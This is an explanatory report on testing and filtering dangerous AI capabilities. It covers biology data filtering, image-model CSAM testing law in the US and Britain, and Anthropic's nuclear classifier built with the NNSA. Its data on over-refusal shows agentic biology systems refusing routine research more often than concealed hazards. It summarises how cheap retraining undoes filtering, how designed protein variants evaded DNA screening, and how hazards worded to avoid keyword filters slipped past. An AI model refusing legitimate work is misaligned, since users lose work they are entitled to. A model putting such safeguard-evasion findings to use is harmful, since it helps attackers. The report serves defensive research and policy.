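In the larger model, token filtering took about twice as much training to undo as document filtering. Rathi and Radford's figures for their largest model imply a ratio of almost nine. The two teams used different model sizes and filtered different shares of the text, so the lower ratio doesn't refute the higher one, but it is a reason to treat the higher one with caution. Suppression took 20 times as much training to undo as document filtering alone, but an attacker still needed only about 2 million tokens, one ten-thousandth of the roughly 20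 billion the larger model had learned from.

These token counts can't be compared directly with the 305 million in Deep Ignorance, because a model may learn to predict a field's style and vocabulary well before it can answer questions about it. Cost is easier to compare. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that one retraining run of the kind O'Brien and colleagues carried out costs about $50 in computing time. They treat such a run as enough to reverse the filter, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present it as an attack their models resisted.

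Maiwald and colleagues, several of them also at the AI Security Institute, measured how much ability lost to data filtering could be restored in models that learn from protein sequences instead of prose. Biologists use such models to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The team trained versions of up to 3 billion parameters with and without viral proteins in the data. Predictions improved as the models grew, but the filtered models improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered ones on viral proteins, compared with 99% as much on other proteins. Further training on the missing sequences restored nearly all the lost ability, for less than $80 even in the largest model.

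Both estimates leave out the cost of finding the right data. This hardly matters for proteins, since most of the sequences are public, but it could matter a great deal for written knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues note that the harmless stand-in documents and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to produce, and suggest that a collection of dangerous material would be harder to assemble. So an outsider's main obstacle is probably getting the data and the expertise to choose it, rather than the computing.

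The developer doesn't face that obstacle if it has kept the data it removed. To filter the data, it had to describe the subject, obtain labelled examples and run a classifier over everything. If it did this well, the removed data contains what it would need to teach the subject to a test version of the model. Filtering keeps the subject from the model, but the staff can still draw on it unless the company deletes the removed data or loses the people who labelled it.

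### Recognising requests about an unknown subject

The concern that a model that knows little about a danger will be worse at guarding against it comes from earlier work on toxic language. Rathi and Radford cite studies by Longpre and colleagues (2024), Li and colleagues (2025) and Maini and colleagues (2025) on models trained on smaller amounts of toxic text. These models produced less toxic text, but they were worse at recognizing it and harder to train to respond properly to toxic requests. O'Brien and colleagues tested some of Maini's models and found that those trained on filtered data did not consistently resist harmful retraining better than those trained on unfiltered data.

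O'Brien and colleagues think the difference lies in what a model needs in order to misbehave. Insulting someone takes only common words and an inclination to use them, so a model trained on data without insults still has most of what it needs to produce them. Scientific facts are precise and appear in few documents, and a model that has not seen them can't easily reconstruct them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, make a similar distinction between help with weapons and offensive text. Casper worked on both papers, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. The distinction explains why filtering prevents a model from giving dangerous answers, but not whether the model can recognise a dangerous question.

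Rathi and Radford tested recognition in two ways. They first trained a probe on each model's internal activity to separate medical from non-medical tokens. The probe worked only slightly less well on the filtered models than on the unfiltered one, and the gap closed as the models grew. Evidently, a model that has never learned medicine still represents whether a text is medical.

They then trained their largest models to refuse health questions while answering ordinary requests, and tested them on new questions of both kinds. The model trained with medical tokens removed refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with masking refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained with document filtering refused ordinary requests almost as often as health questions,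 so it had hardly learned to tell the two apart.

This result only partly eases the worry, because document filtering, the method used in Deep Ignorance, did make refusals harder to teach in this test. Rathi and Radford don't establish why removing tokens should work so much better. They suggest that a model can separate tokens it has been trained on from tokens it hasn't, which is easier than judging toxicity, where the words are familiar and only their use is offensive.

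If that is the mechanism, it has a limit, which the paper also demonstrates. Rathi and Radford tested whether the models' internal activity could separate text on neurology from text on infectious disease, two fields within the removed subject. The filtered models did poorly. Both fields would be unfamiliar to a model that has learned neither. Rathi and Radford consider this good enough for refusal, since the model only has to decline what it can't answer.

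Recognising the topic of a request may not be good enough for a product used by biologists. Suppose that 10,000 of every million conversations concern virology and 10 of those are attempts at misuse. A model that recognises virology perfectly, but can't distinguish one virology request from another, has to allow all 10,000 or refuse them all. If it refuses, it stops the 10 attempts but also turns away 9,990 legitimate conversations. The developer needs the model to tell misuse from legitimate work within the field, and that is where there is the least evidence that a model can recognise dangerous requests without having learned the dangerous biology.

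Lee, Han and Yun (2026), at the South Korean company NAVER, found direct evidence in *Mark, Don't Erase* that knowledge helps with this finer distinction. They continued training finished models on documents about hazardous biology, with a special marker before each hazardous sentence. Then they trained the models to refuse hazardous questions when the marker was absent and to answer the same questions when it was present. The marker never appears in the public service, so users get the refusal.

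For comparison, the team trained another copy with the same refusals but without the hazardous answers. The table gives the results for the largest Qwen model on multiple-choice questions.

| Version | Hazardous questions answered correctly | Benign questions answered correctly | Virology questions refused, of 166 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the experiment | 79.2% | 79.7% | not reported |
| Trained only to refuse | 1.9% | 47.9% | 97 |
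| Trained to refuse and to answer | 17.9% | 74.2% | 33 |

The virology questions come from a general knowledge test and are benign, though similar to the hazardous ones. Learning the forbidden answers cut the model's mistaken refusals by two thirds. It also made the model answer more of the hazardous questions, so part of the improvement came from trading safety for usefulness.

To isolate the role of knowledge, Lee and colleagues varied the share of hazardous training answers that were correct, from 30% to 100%, and kept the refusals the same. They defined selectivity as

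1 − (refusal rate on benign questions / refusal rate on hazardous questions),

which is 0 for a model that refuses both equally and 1 for a model that refuses only the hazardous ones. Models that retained more of the hazardous knowledge were more selective, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs.

That is a moderate relationship, and none of these models lacked knowledge in the way a filtered model does. All of them had learned the field before the experiment, and the least informed ones were then trained on wrong answers, which could confuse a model more than a gap in its knowledge would. Still, the result is more relevant to the developer's problem than the test with health questions is, because the models had to distinguish between closely related material within one field.

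Knowing about dangerous biology isn't enough to make a model good at recognizing hazardous requests either. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from the biology software company LatchBio, describes a test of 16 combinations of commercial models and the software that runs them. Fourteen experts wrote 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that looked like research but concealed a hazard. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% for the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% for the concealed hazards, and combinations that refused many of one kind also refused many of the other.

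LatchBio attributes this to wording, because the routine tasks contained more of the terms that trigger safeguards, while the experts had kept such terms out of the hazardous ones. Most of the refusals came from filters that stopped a request before the model could process it. When the testers asked the systems only to judge whether a task was safe, two models caught between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazards, compared with 13% when asked to do the work. LatchBio has a commercial interest in fewer refusals, and its hazardous tasks were designed to avoid triggering keyword filters, so the comparison favours its complaint. But the results are a fair warning that vocabulary can still trigger a safeguard backed by an expert model.

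So a filtered model can probably tell that a request belongs to the forbidden subject, at least after the right kind of filtering, but it probably can't be trusted to judge requests within that subject. The developer can leave that judgment to a separate classifier or a reviewer who knows the subject. This is another reason to keep the labelled documents, because the developer can use them to train a classifier for conversations as well as one for the training data. However, research papers are a poor substitute for examples of how people ask.

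### Keeping a version that knows

A developer that wants to measure the forbidden capability could train two models, one with the dangerous text and one without, but at the largest scale a second training run is very expensive. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, get both versions from one run. They add a small module to the network for each sensitive subject. The virology module, for example, learns from every batch of virology text, while the rest of the network learns from only some of those batches. Knowledge of virology therefore collects in the virology module, and switching off that module after training gives a model that behaves much like one trained on data with the virology filtered out.

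The team tried this with virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language in a model with 800 million parameters, and tested how the method scaled up to 5 billion. The modular models closely matched separately filtered ones in what they kept and what they lost. In a trial with children's stories, each module held one type of story. With a module switched on, the model's loss on that type matched an ordinary model's after 95% of its training. For separately filtered models, the figure was 96%. Training five versions took about as much compute as training one.

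The two versions are useful for testing because they share everything except the module. A tester can put the same questions to both and attribute the difference to the removed subject. This is harder with a helpful-only model whose extra training has changed other behaviour too. A developer could also give approved outside users the module for their own field without the others. Resistance to attack is less well established. Roland and colleagues retrained their models on only about half a million tokens, to represent what they describe as a limited adversary, and they expect a larger effort to recover part of the removed ability.

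The marker used by Lee and colleagues also yields a restricted and an unrestricted version, in a single set of weights. Users gained nothing by typing the marker themselves, and the model refused slightly more often when they did. But the developer must keep control of the weights and of the software that feeds text into the model, because the weights contain all the hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest a simpler method for a filtered model that runs on the developer's own servers. The model can use documents it wasn't trained on, so the developer could connect it to a library on the sensitive subject only for trusted users.

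None of these arrangements suits a model whose weights are public. The developer would have to publish the model without the module or the library, then assess how easily someone else could supply the missing part.

### Putting the competence back to measure the danger

OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the training data for its gpt-oss models and trained them to refuse, but anyone who downloaded the weights could try to undo both. In August 2025, before it released the weights, OpenAI tried this itself, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. OpenAI collected tasks related to creating biological threats and trained the larger model to do as well on them as it could while browsing the web. It did the same for cyberattacks with a different set of tasks.

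In Deep Ignorance, the combination of retraining and outside documents defeated every defence, so this test was more demanding than asking the filtered model questions. The altered model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI offered only through its own servers and had rated below its "High" level for biology. It was at most slightly better at biology than the open-weight models that others had already published. OpenAI counted these results in favour of the release.

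How reassuring these results are depends on how hard OpenAI tried, since an attacker who found better training tasks could get further. OpenAI also judged its own work, by comparison with models available that summer. But the company had the skill and computing power that most attackers lack, and it could have learned very little about what would happen after the release by testing the unmodified model. OpenAI trained the model for a use it forbids to find out how risky it was to rely on the model's lack of knowledge about dangerous biology.

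Microsoft led a study that applied the same approach to a safeguard outside AI companies. Firms that make DNA to order screen customers' requests with software that largely compares them with known dangerous sequences. Protein design software can now propose a sequence that differs greatly from a known dangerous one but might do the same thing. In *Strengthening Nucleic Acid Biosecurity Screening Against Generative Protein Design Tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues tested whether such sequences would get past the screening.

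Researchers started with 72 proteins of concern, including toxins, and used openly available design tools to generate more than 70,000 variants. They worked only on computers and did not make the proteins. Four screening programs could not reliably detect the variants. After the software's suppliers worked with the researchers on corrections, the programs caught about 97% of the variants judged most likely to keep their function.

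Without the generated variants, the suppliers could not have counted what their programs missed or tested a correction. However, the 97% figure relies on computer predictions of which variants would work. Some of the variants that the programs missed may be harmless, and some that the team set aside as unlikely to function may be dangerous. Testing this directly would require making dangerous proteins in a laboratory.

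The team privately told the screening companies about the weakness before publishing it. The journal article still left out the sequences and parts of the method. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit in Geneva, holds the restricted data and code, sorted by hazard level. Researchers who want access have to say who they are and what they intend to do, and the organisation's experts decide on each request.

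## Child sexual abuse imagery: when the test itself is a crime

The team that tested DNA screening could study dangerous protein designs on a computer without making the proteins. But if a tester asks an image model for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) and the model complies, the tester has made an illegal image.

Criminal law bans child sexual abuse material (CSAM), so a developer can't exempt its own staff from the ban. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), which explains to Parliament why ministers wanted a new power over testing, describes companies as either legally blocked from testing for CSAM or at serious legal risk if they try. It adds that developers therefore can't tell when a safeguard fails or whether a fix has worked.

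The ban covers images made by AI because they also harm children. According to the UK government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), offenders generate abuse images of children they know or of earlier victims, and use AI images for grooming and blackmail. In 2025 the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and works to have them removed, identified 3,443 AI-made abuse videos. The percentage rise given in the factsheet implies that it identified only 13 in 2024.

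The law allows developers to test some parts of an image service. They can run the classifier that reads requests with the image model switched off, so no image is created. But testing the classifier that checks finished images requires images, and testing the whole service means trying to get a forbidden image past every safeguard. A worst-case test, like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, is harder still because it would mean adapting an image model to produce abuse images. Parliament has made adapting a model in this way a separate offence in Britain.

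### No federal exemption in the United States

AI-generated CSAM is generally illegal in the United States, but not always. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, writes in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM* (2024) that the constitutional right to free speech protects some of this material, but not, for example, faked pornographic images of teenage girls. Testers can't rely on this protection because they can't know beforehand which kind of material a model will return. Pfefferkorn also expects platforms to report all of it, lawful or not, so an outsider who tests another company's service might well be reported.

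*How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025) explains that no federal rule protects companies or researchers who test whether AI models can produce child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their possession laws, but testers there are still subject to the stricter federal law. Only the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the non-profit that receives companies' reports of CSAM, has federal authorisation to handle it.

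This affects organisations that build detectors as well as those that build image models. Thorn, an American non-profit that develops technology against child sexual abuse, can't keep the images its software is supposed to find. When one of its models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners authorised to store and review the material. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that this slows the work and makes it depend on good relations with those partners. He also said Thorn would do more red-teaming if it were clearer which parts are legally risky.

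Thorn's case suggests that working with outside partners can preserve the ability to recognize abuse imagery, but more slowly. These partners already hold real images and can run a detector on them. This doesn't measure how readily a new image model produces such material, because someone would have to use the model to find out.

In 2024 several companies, including Meta and Microsoft, committed to Thorn's Safety by Design principles, which include red-teaming for AI-generated CSAM, though the law may prevent them from doing this testing in full. In *How Red Teaming Can Help Reduce Child Safety Risks in Generative AI*, the Tech Coalition, an industry body, asks testers to imitate real offenders "while remaining within applicable legal boundaries". Few companies describe how they test in practice. Anthropic told Mithani that its experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material, but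 didn't explain how.

### Testing with a harmless combination

In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the usual substitutes for direct testing as "indirect and imperfect methods". The best-known substitute relies on image models' ability to combine things they learned separately. For example, a model that has seen astronauts and horses can draw an astronaut on a horse. Thorn therefore suggests that a model able to depict a child and a nude adult can also produce sexual images of children. A developer can lawfully check for both abilities.

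If that assumption is right and a model needs both concepts, a developer might prevent the combination by removing one from the training data. The organisations Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend removing pictures of children from any collection that includes adult sexual content. OpenAI, Meta and Google are among the companies that have pledged to follow their recommendations.

A team that includes Elissa Redmiles of Georgetown University tested how well this filtering works. Redmiles told Mithani in 2025 that, in an early result, the model could still produce a harmless combination, a child wearing glasses, after an automatic filter had removed about 94% of the images of a concept such as children. The results of the full study, *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025), are somewhat less favourable to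 filtering than the early figure suggests.

Removing only known CSAM from the training data is not enough if a model can combine children and nudity on its own. An earlier team removed every picture of a person, which was effective but made the model far less useful because it could not draw people at all. Explicit material is hard to define, and versions of the image model Stable Diffusion trained without pictures rated as highly explicit could still produce explicit ones. Creţu and colleagues therefore chose to remove any depiction of someone under 18, including drawings and pictures that show only part of the body.

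They compared more than 20 ways of finding pictures of children. The best result came from combining a model that processes the picture and its caption with a search of the caption for 556 words and phrases that refer to children. In one collection of 2.3 million images, this found 93.9% of the pictures of children and missed about 9,800. It also wrongly flagged 35% of the pictures without children. In a second collection of 34 million images, it found only 87.3% of the pictures of children and missed about 519,000. A more accurate method existed for the second collection, but using it to label every image, one at a time, would have taken more than 30 years.

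The researchers then trained image models from scratch on each collection, with and without the filter, and tried to make the models produce pictures of children wearing glasses. They chose glasses because glasses, like nudity, can affect how recognisable a person is and whether the person looks like a child, but don't raise ethical concerns. Human raters judged whether each picture showed what the researchers had asked for.

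If an attempt succeeds with probability r, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. The study measures difficulty by Q, the smallest number of attempts that raises this chance to 95%. The table shows Q and the average age raters estimated for the children in successful pictures.

| Model | Q, smaller collection | Q, larger collection | Perceived age, smaller | Perceived age, larger |
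|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | baseline | baseline | 7.6 | 7.4 |
| Filtered, prompts from a list | 12 | 9 | 15.0 | 15.4 |
| Filtered, prompts improved by software | 9 | 7 | 14.6 | 13.9 |
| Filtered, then retrained on pictures of children | baseline + 1 | same as baseline | 11.3 | 9.9 |

Filtering made the combination harder to produce, but even in the most difficult case more than one attempt in five succeeded. The clearest effect was on age. The filtered models mostly produced images of teenagers, perhaps because the filter missed more of them or because the models were adapting what they had learned about adults. That may matter to offenders, who differ in the ages they look for, but the researchers' definition of a child includes 15-year-olds.

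Creţu and colleagues also propose a standard for calling a model secure. Let t₁ be the time an attacker needs to alter the model, t₂ the time to generate and check one picture, and t_max a period long enough to discourage the attacker, for which they suggest 20 years. The model is secure against that attacker if

t₁ + t₂Q ≥ t_max.

An outsider who can't alter the model has t₁ = 0, so the search time depends only on Q. If each picture takes one minute, Q would have to be about 10.5 million for the search to last 20 years, which means a success rate of roughly one in 3.5 million. The filtered models succeed far more often than that. A developer also could not confirm such a low rate by testing, because the rule of three would require about 10.5 million attempts without a single success.

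For a model that anyone can download, protection depends on t₁, and altering the model should take about as much effort as training a new one, but it took very little. Retraining on ordinary pictures of children restored almost all the lost ability, and the filter made no significant difference when the researchers adapted models to depict particular children. To test what a perfect filter would achieve, they used a cartoon character that first appeared after an existing model had been trained. The model could not draw the character on request, but after retraining on pictures of it, the model drew it wearing glasses in more than 80 of 100 attempts.

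The researchers conclude that removing images of children from the training data gives limited protection to models kept on a company's servers and none to downloadable ones. Removing the images also changed how the models depicted women and made one model worse at drawing playgrounds.

A child in glasses is only a stand-in for abuse imagery, and the test may overstate the danger. Some of the pictures the filter missed may have shown children wearing glasses, so a model could have learned the combination directly. A developer that removes known CSAM gives its model far fewer such examples, or none, and may also remove adult nudity, whereas the researchers left glasses in. The test may also understate the danger, because the researchers' models were small by commercial standards. The model trained on the larger collection needed fewer attempts, which suggests that bigger models would combine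 concepts more easily.

The proxy also doesn't test most of a finished product's safeguards, because a request for a child in glasses doesn't trigger a refusal and no classifier will block the picture. So the test is good evidence that filtering alone is a weak safeguard, but it doesn't measure how often a service with refusals and classifiers would produce the forbidden image, which is the figure a developer most needs before release.

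### A safe harbour on the model of computer security

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) uses "safe harbour" to mean legal protection for hackers who do research in good faith. Much of the earlier discussion was about companies that threaten to close researchers' accounts. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* examined seven leading developers and found that none offered outside researchers comprehensive protection. For CSAM, a company's promise of protection would not be enough, because a company can waive its own terms of service but not the criminal law.

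Pfefferkorn and her colleagues at Stanford proposed in July 2025 that Congress pass a narrow law allowing companies to red-team their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. Their precedent is a 2022 Justice Department policy that excluded "good-faith security research" from charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Before that, researchers had reason to keep quiet about weaknesses they found in computer systems, because reporting them could lead to prosecution.

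Mithani describes several ways to provide similar cover for testers of image models:

- Congress could pass a law, which Pfefferkorn thinks would have the most effect.
- The Justice Department could publish a "comfort letter" promising not to prosecute, or the president could issue an executive order. A later administration could withdraw either one.
- Single companies could make private agreements with the department, but Pfefferkorn objects that this would not scale.

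A comfort letter from the Justice Department would not bind state prosecutors, so a tester could still be prosecuted under state law in a state without an exemption for testing. Arkansas has such an exemption, but it does not protect testers from federal prosecution.

The law on child sexual abuse imagery, like the law on computer hacking, punished people looking for weaknesses along with those exploiting them, and was likely to deter only the former. But a security researcher who breaks into a system in good faith can report the flaw and leave, while a tester who gets an image from a model has created something that remains illegal to keep, may show a real child's face and could leak. A safe harbour for image testing therefore has to regulate how testers store, review and destroy the images, as well as excuse the attempt to produce them.

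Pfefferkorn told Mithani that some people in Congress also oppose the proposal because they see it as a favour to large technology companies that they think deserve punishment. She recommends a short bill modelled on the REPORT Act of 2024, which made companies preserve their reports of CSAM for a year and passed the Senate by unanimous consent.

German law shows a further reason why a company might prefer not to know whether its model can produce this imagery. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026), which two public prosecutors wrote with academics, applies the German criminal code to invented cases. The person who deliberately generates the image is the main offender. The company itself cannot be guilty under German criminal law, but a developer, a researcher or the head of a company may be liable for supporting the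 offence, depending on whether they acted with intent and on matters such as how well they moderated the output. A tester who deliberately requests such an image therefore risks criminal liability unless an exception applies. And because conditional intent can be enough, a developer that confirmed the weakness and released the model anyway might be worse off than one that never tested for it. A safe harbour that covered the test but not what the company did with the result would leave this incentive in place.

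### Grok and the argument for reform

In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, was criticised for producing sexual images, including some of children. Pfefferkorn wrote in the *New York Times* that companies like xAI should rigorously test how people can manipulate their models into making illegal sexual content, then fix the weaknesses they find. She argued that current law deters them from such testing because it doesn't properly distinguish well-meaning testers from malicious users. According to Newser's summary, she also wanted a safe harbour and immediate hearings in Congress on the "Grok debacle".

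*Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, agrees that the law should change but doubts that xAI wants a much safer model, since Grok's selling point is being supposedly "unfiltered". The post expects that nobody at xAI would defend CSAM, but that the company would find most other sexual content permissible.

The objection is a good one, because legal risk would explain the episode only if xAI wanted to run tests and held back for fear of the law. xAI could have learned a good deal legally. It could have checked whether Grok would make a sexual picture of a consenting adult and whether it would draw a child. On Thorn's assumption, if Grok did both, that would have been a warning. xAI could also have tested its request classifier separately. But it could not have measured how often the whole service would fail without legal risk.

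Other companies have released image tools under the same legal restrictions. The IWF (2026) complains that some services launched generative tools without adequate safeguards, and warns of companies that put users' attention and market share ahead of safety. A safe harbour would help only companies that are willing to test but afraid to, and a legal duty would be needed for the rest. Grok therefore illustrates well the harm that testing should prevent, but it is weak evidence that a ban on testing caused that harm.

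### Authorised testers in Britain

Britain has passed a law that lets a minister authorise testers. The first draft of the power allowed tests only to investigate tools for generating abuse images. In November 2025 the government replaced it with a version that also covers extreme pornography and intimate images made without consent. Lord Hanson, the Home Office minister responsible, told the House of Lords that testers could face prosecution if they created illegal images during a test, according to Hansard's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). He said the law's defence for authorised testers could help a company understand what its models can do and "design out harmful outputs".

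Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* lets the Secretary of State make regulations that give authorised people a defence when they test technology to investigate whether it may have been made or adapted to create prohibited material, or to find out whether it could be used for that. The first purpose fits a tool suspected of being built for abuse, and the second a new general-purpose model before its release. Section 112 lists the offences that the defence can cover, including making, distributing and possessing indecent images of children.

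The list also includes the Act's new image-generator offence, in sections 72 to 74. It will be a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to make, adapt, possess or supply a program or service for creating child sexual abuse images. The government says the offence targets offenders who optimise models for abuse, not ordinary AI developers. But a developer that retrained its own model to measure the worst case might well be adapting it in this way. The new offence has a defence for acts meant to prevent, detect or investigate crime, and others for the security services and the communications regulator, Ofcom. A developer could argue that safety testing prevents crime, but even if a court agreed, the defence would cover only the generator offence. The developer would still need a defence to the older offence of making the images.

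Sections 111 and 112 came into force on 29 June 2026, but that alone did not make any test legal. Section 111 only lets the minister make regulations, and nobody can rely on the defence until the minister has made them and authorised a tester under them. The image-generator offence had not come into force by late August 2026, but the older laws against making and possessing the images already applied.

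The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) lists AI developers and charities such as the IWF as candidates for authorisation. The minister could also authorise civil servants. AISI expects only a small number of organisations to be authorised. It is working with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, to consult industry, child-safety organisations, police and academics on the conditions. These should prevent leaks, limit what testers may do and protect the wellbeing of those who have to look at the results.

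The Act sets out only a framework for this. The minister can attach conditions to an authorisation, change, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to cover the cost. Regulations can make breaching a condition a crime, punishable by at most a fine. Parliament must approve the regulations, but the minister can grant each authorisation without its approval. The UK government justifies this by saying that the list of testers will change and that delay could leave a gap in testing. The drawback is that Parliament will not scrutinise the choice of testers, and that choice may matter more to the system's safety than the wording of the defence.

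The conditions could require each round of testing to stop at the first illegal image, so that a round creates at most one. This would lose little information. If a model's safeguards fail on one attempt in five, the first illegal image will appear after five attempts on average. Stopping there gives only a rough estimate of the failure rate, but the developer doesn't need a precise one to know that the model isn't ready. If 3,000 varied attempts produce no illegal images, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 0.1%.

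The Act treats tools for making intimate images of adults differently. Since 29 June 2026 it has been an offence to make or supply a generator of such images, but a company has a defence if it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. That defence gives companies a good reason to test their tools, which they can do with adults who agree to be depicted. Children cannot consent, so the law has to authorise testing for images of children before a company can do it.

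Authorised testing will also miss much of the misuse. AISI points out that checks before release can't fully prevent abuse, because offenders keep trying to misuse models afterwards, especially ones they can run on their own computers. A good result for the original model is weak evidence of what someone could turn it into, as the retraining results of Creţu and colleagues show. Testers could try such changes themselves to see how easy they are, if the regulations allow it. AISI and Thorn have also published a protocol for developers and platforms that host models, which lists reliable detection of CSAM in training data and model outputs as an unsolved problem.

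### Offenders who pose as testers

Mithani reports a fear that offenders would pose as safety workers to use an exemption. The exemption would probably not give them much new ability, because offenders already adapt models that anyone can download, and they sell the results to one another. But it would give them an excuse if the police found the images.

How well testing works as an excuse depends on what a defendant has to prove. If good faith is enough, anyone caught with AI-generated images can claim to have been testing a model, and prosecutors have to argue about motives. Pfefferkorn would limit immunity to people whom a company employs or has under contract, which a court can check. That is a considerable improvement, though an offender might set up a company, download a model and employ himself to test it. The British system guards against this more firmly because it requires the minister's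 authorisation before the test.

An approved organisation may still have a bad employee. The UK government says it wants the power to create new offences because an authorised tester might seriously breach the safety conditions. A fine seems a light penalty for a tester who keeps or passes on the images. The regulations will have to specify whether such a tester also loses the defence and can be charged with the main offence.

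A narrower exemption makes testing depend more on the developer's consent. Creţu and her colleagues, most of whom work at universities and research institutes, found serious weaknesses in a safeguard that OpenAI, Meta and Google had pledged to adopt. They needed nobody's permission because they used a lawful proxy. If they wanted to check the result on a commercial product with the real forbidden category, under Pfefferkorn's rule they would need a contract with the company whose safeguard they doubted. In Britain they could apply to the minister instead, and the company could not veto the test unless the regulations allowed it to.

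## Nuclear weapons: the answers are secret from the developer

Britain had to create a class of authorised testers for abuse imagery. The United States already has people who may lawfully know the secret answers to questions about nuclear weapons, but they work for the government or its laboratories, not for AI companies.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines Restricted Data as all data on designing, making or using atomic weapons and on producing the nuclear material for them, unless the government has declassified it. Unlike most classified information, Restricted Data is secret without an official deciding that it should be, and the definition applies regardless of who produced the data, so lawyers call it "born secret". In 1979 the government used the Act against *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to publish an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, although the journalist had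 worked from unclassified sources. A judge blocked the article for several months, and the government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere. The courts never settled how far the Act reaches, and it is unclear how it would apply to a design that a model pieces together from public documents.

A capability evaluation needs someone who knows the right answers. A developer's staff can mark answers about reactor physics, the history of weapons programmes or export controls, because the facts are public. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI's red team tested whether GPT-4 could help someone develop, acquire or disperse nuclear, radiological and other weapons. The team found that the model could give general information on common routes to a weapon, including past successful attempts. Testers can establish this without access to secrets. But the answers that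 matter most are those that go beyond the public record, and a tester without a security clearance can't tell whether a design detail in them is correct or a plausible mistake.

A former weapons designer hired by the developer couldn't write an answer key for colleagues without a clearance, because people who have held one must still keep what they learned secret. And if a model did produce a correct design, the company might be holding Restricted Data, which its staff would not be allowed to keep or discuss.

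### The arrangement with the nuclear agency

Anthropic gets around this by having the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) do the testing. The NNSA is the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear weapons and works against their spread. The partnership began in early 2024 (Anthropic has given both February and April). According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA staff first tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time a leading AI model had run in a top secret environment.

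After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA and Anthropic started work on a safeguard, which Anthropic described in August 2025. The NNSA drew up a list of indicators that separate worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed sharing with Anthropic, whose staff then built a classifier from it.

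To check the classifier, Anthropic and the NNSA needed conversations that both could see. The NNSA couldn't share secret material, and Anthropic wanted to protect its users' data. So Anthropic used example prompts from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked the scores against the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the cycle.

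Anthropic receives much less information about what its models can do. It wrote in its late 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 that it runs no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own. The NNSA gives it "only high-level metrics and guidance", and the company doesn't publish the results.

Secrecy may not be the only reason Anthropic ran no evaluations of its own for nuclear weapons. It ran none for chemical weapons either, and there it explained that it gives priority to biology. A company could test the public part of nuclear knowledge itself, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. The NNSA would then need to test only what requires a clearance.

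### What the published test shows

The classifier detected 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the size of the test set at more than 300 prompts. Anthropic's account doesn't give the split between harmful and harmless prompts, but it follows from the three percentages. If h is the harmful share, and all the errors are missed harmful prompts, then

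1 − 0.052h = 0.962,

which makes h about 73%. For a set of exactly 300, the results would look roughly like this:

| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 208 | 0 |
| Not flagged | 11 | 81 |
| Total | 219 | 81 |

The classifier raised no false alarms, but it was tested on only about 80 harmless prompts. By the rule of three, its true false-alarm rate could still be nearly 4%, which would mean almost 400 false flags in 10,000 harmless conversations about nuclear subjects. Real attempts at misuse are so rare that far fewer false flags would make them hard to find. Anthropic took the result to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions, but the test was too small to support that conclusion.

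The detection rate is better supported because it is based on about 220 prompts. If the prompts were independent, the true rate for prompts of this kind probably lies between 91% and 97%. They may not have been, because Anthropic generated them from a smaller number of examples. Anthropic also adjusted the classifier between rounds and doesn't make clear whether the final figures come from new prompts. If they come from prompts that had already guided the adjustments, they would be too favourable.

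The 96% figure that led the news coverage, including Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), is the least useful of the three. It depends on the mix of test prompts, almost three quarters of which were harmful. In real traffic, where very few conversations are attempts to build a weapon, a classifier that never flagged anything would score above 99%.

### News about the Middle East

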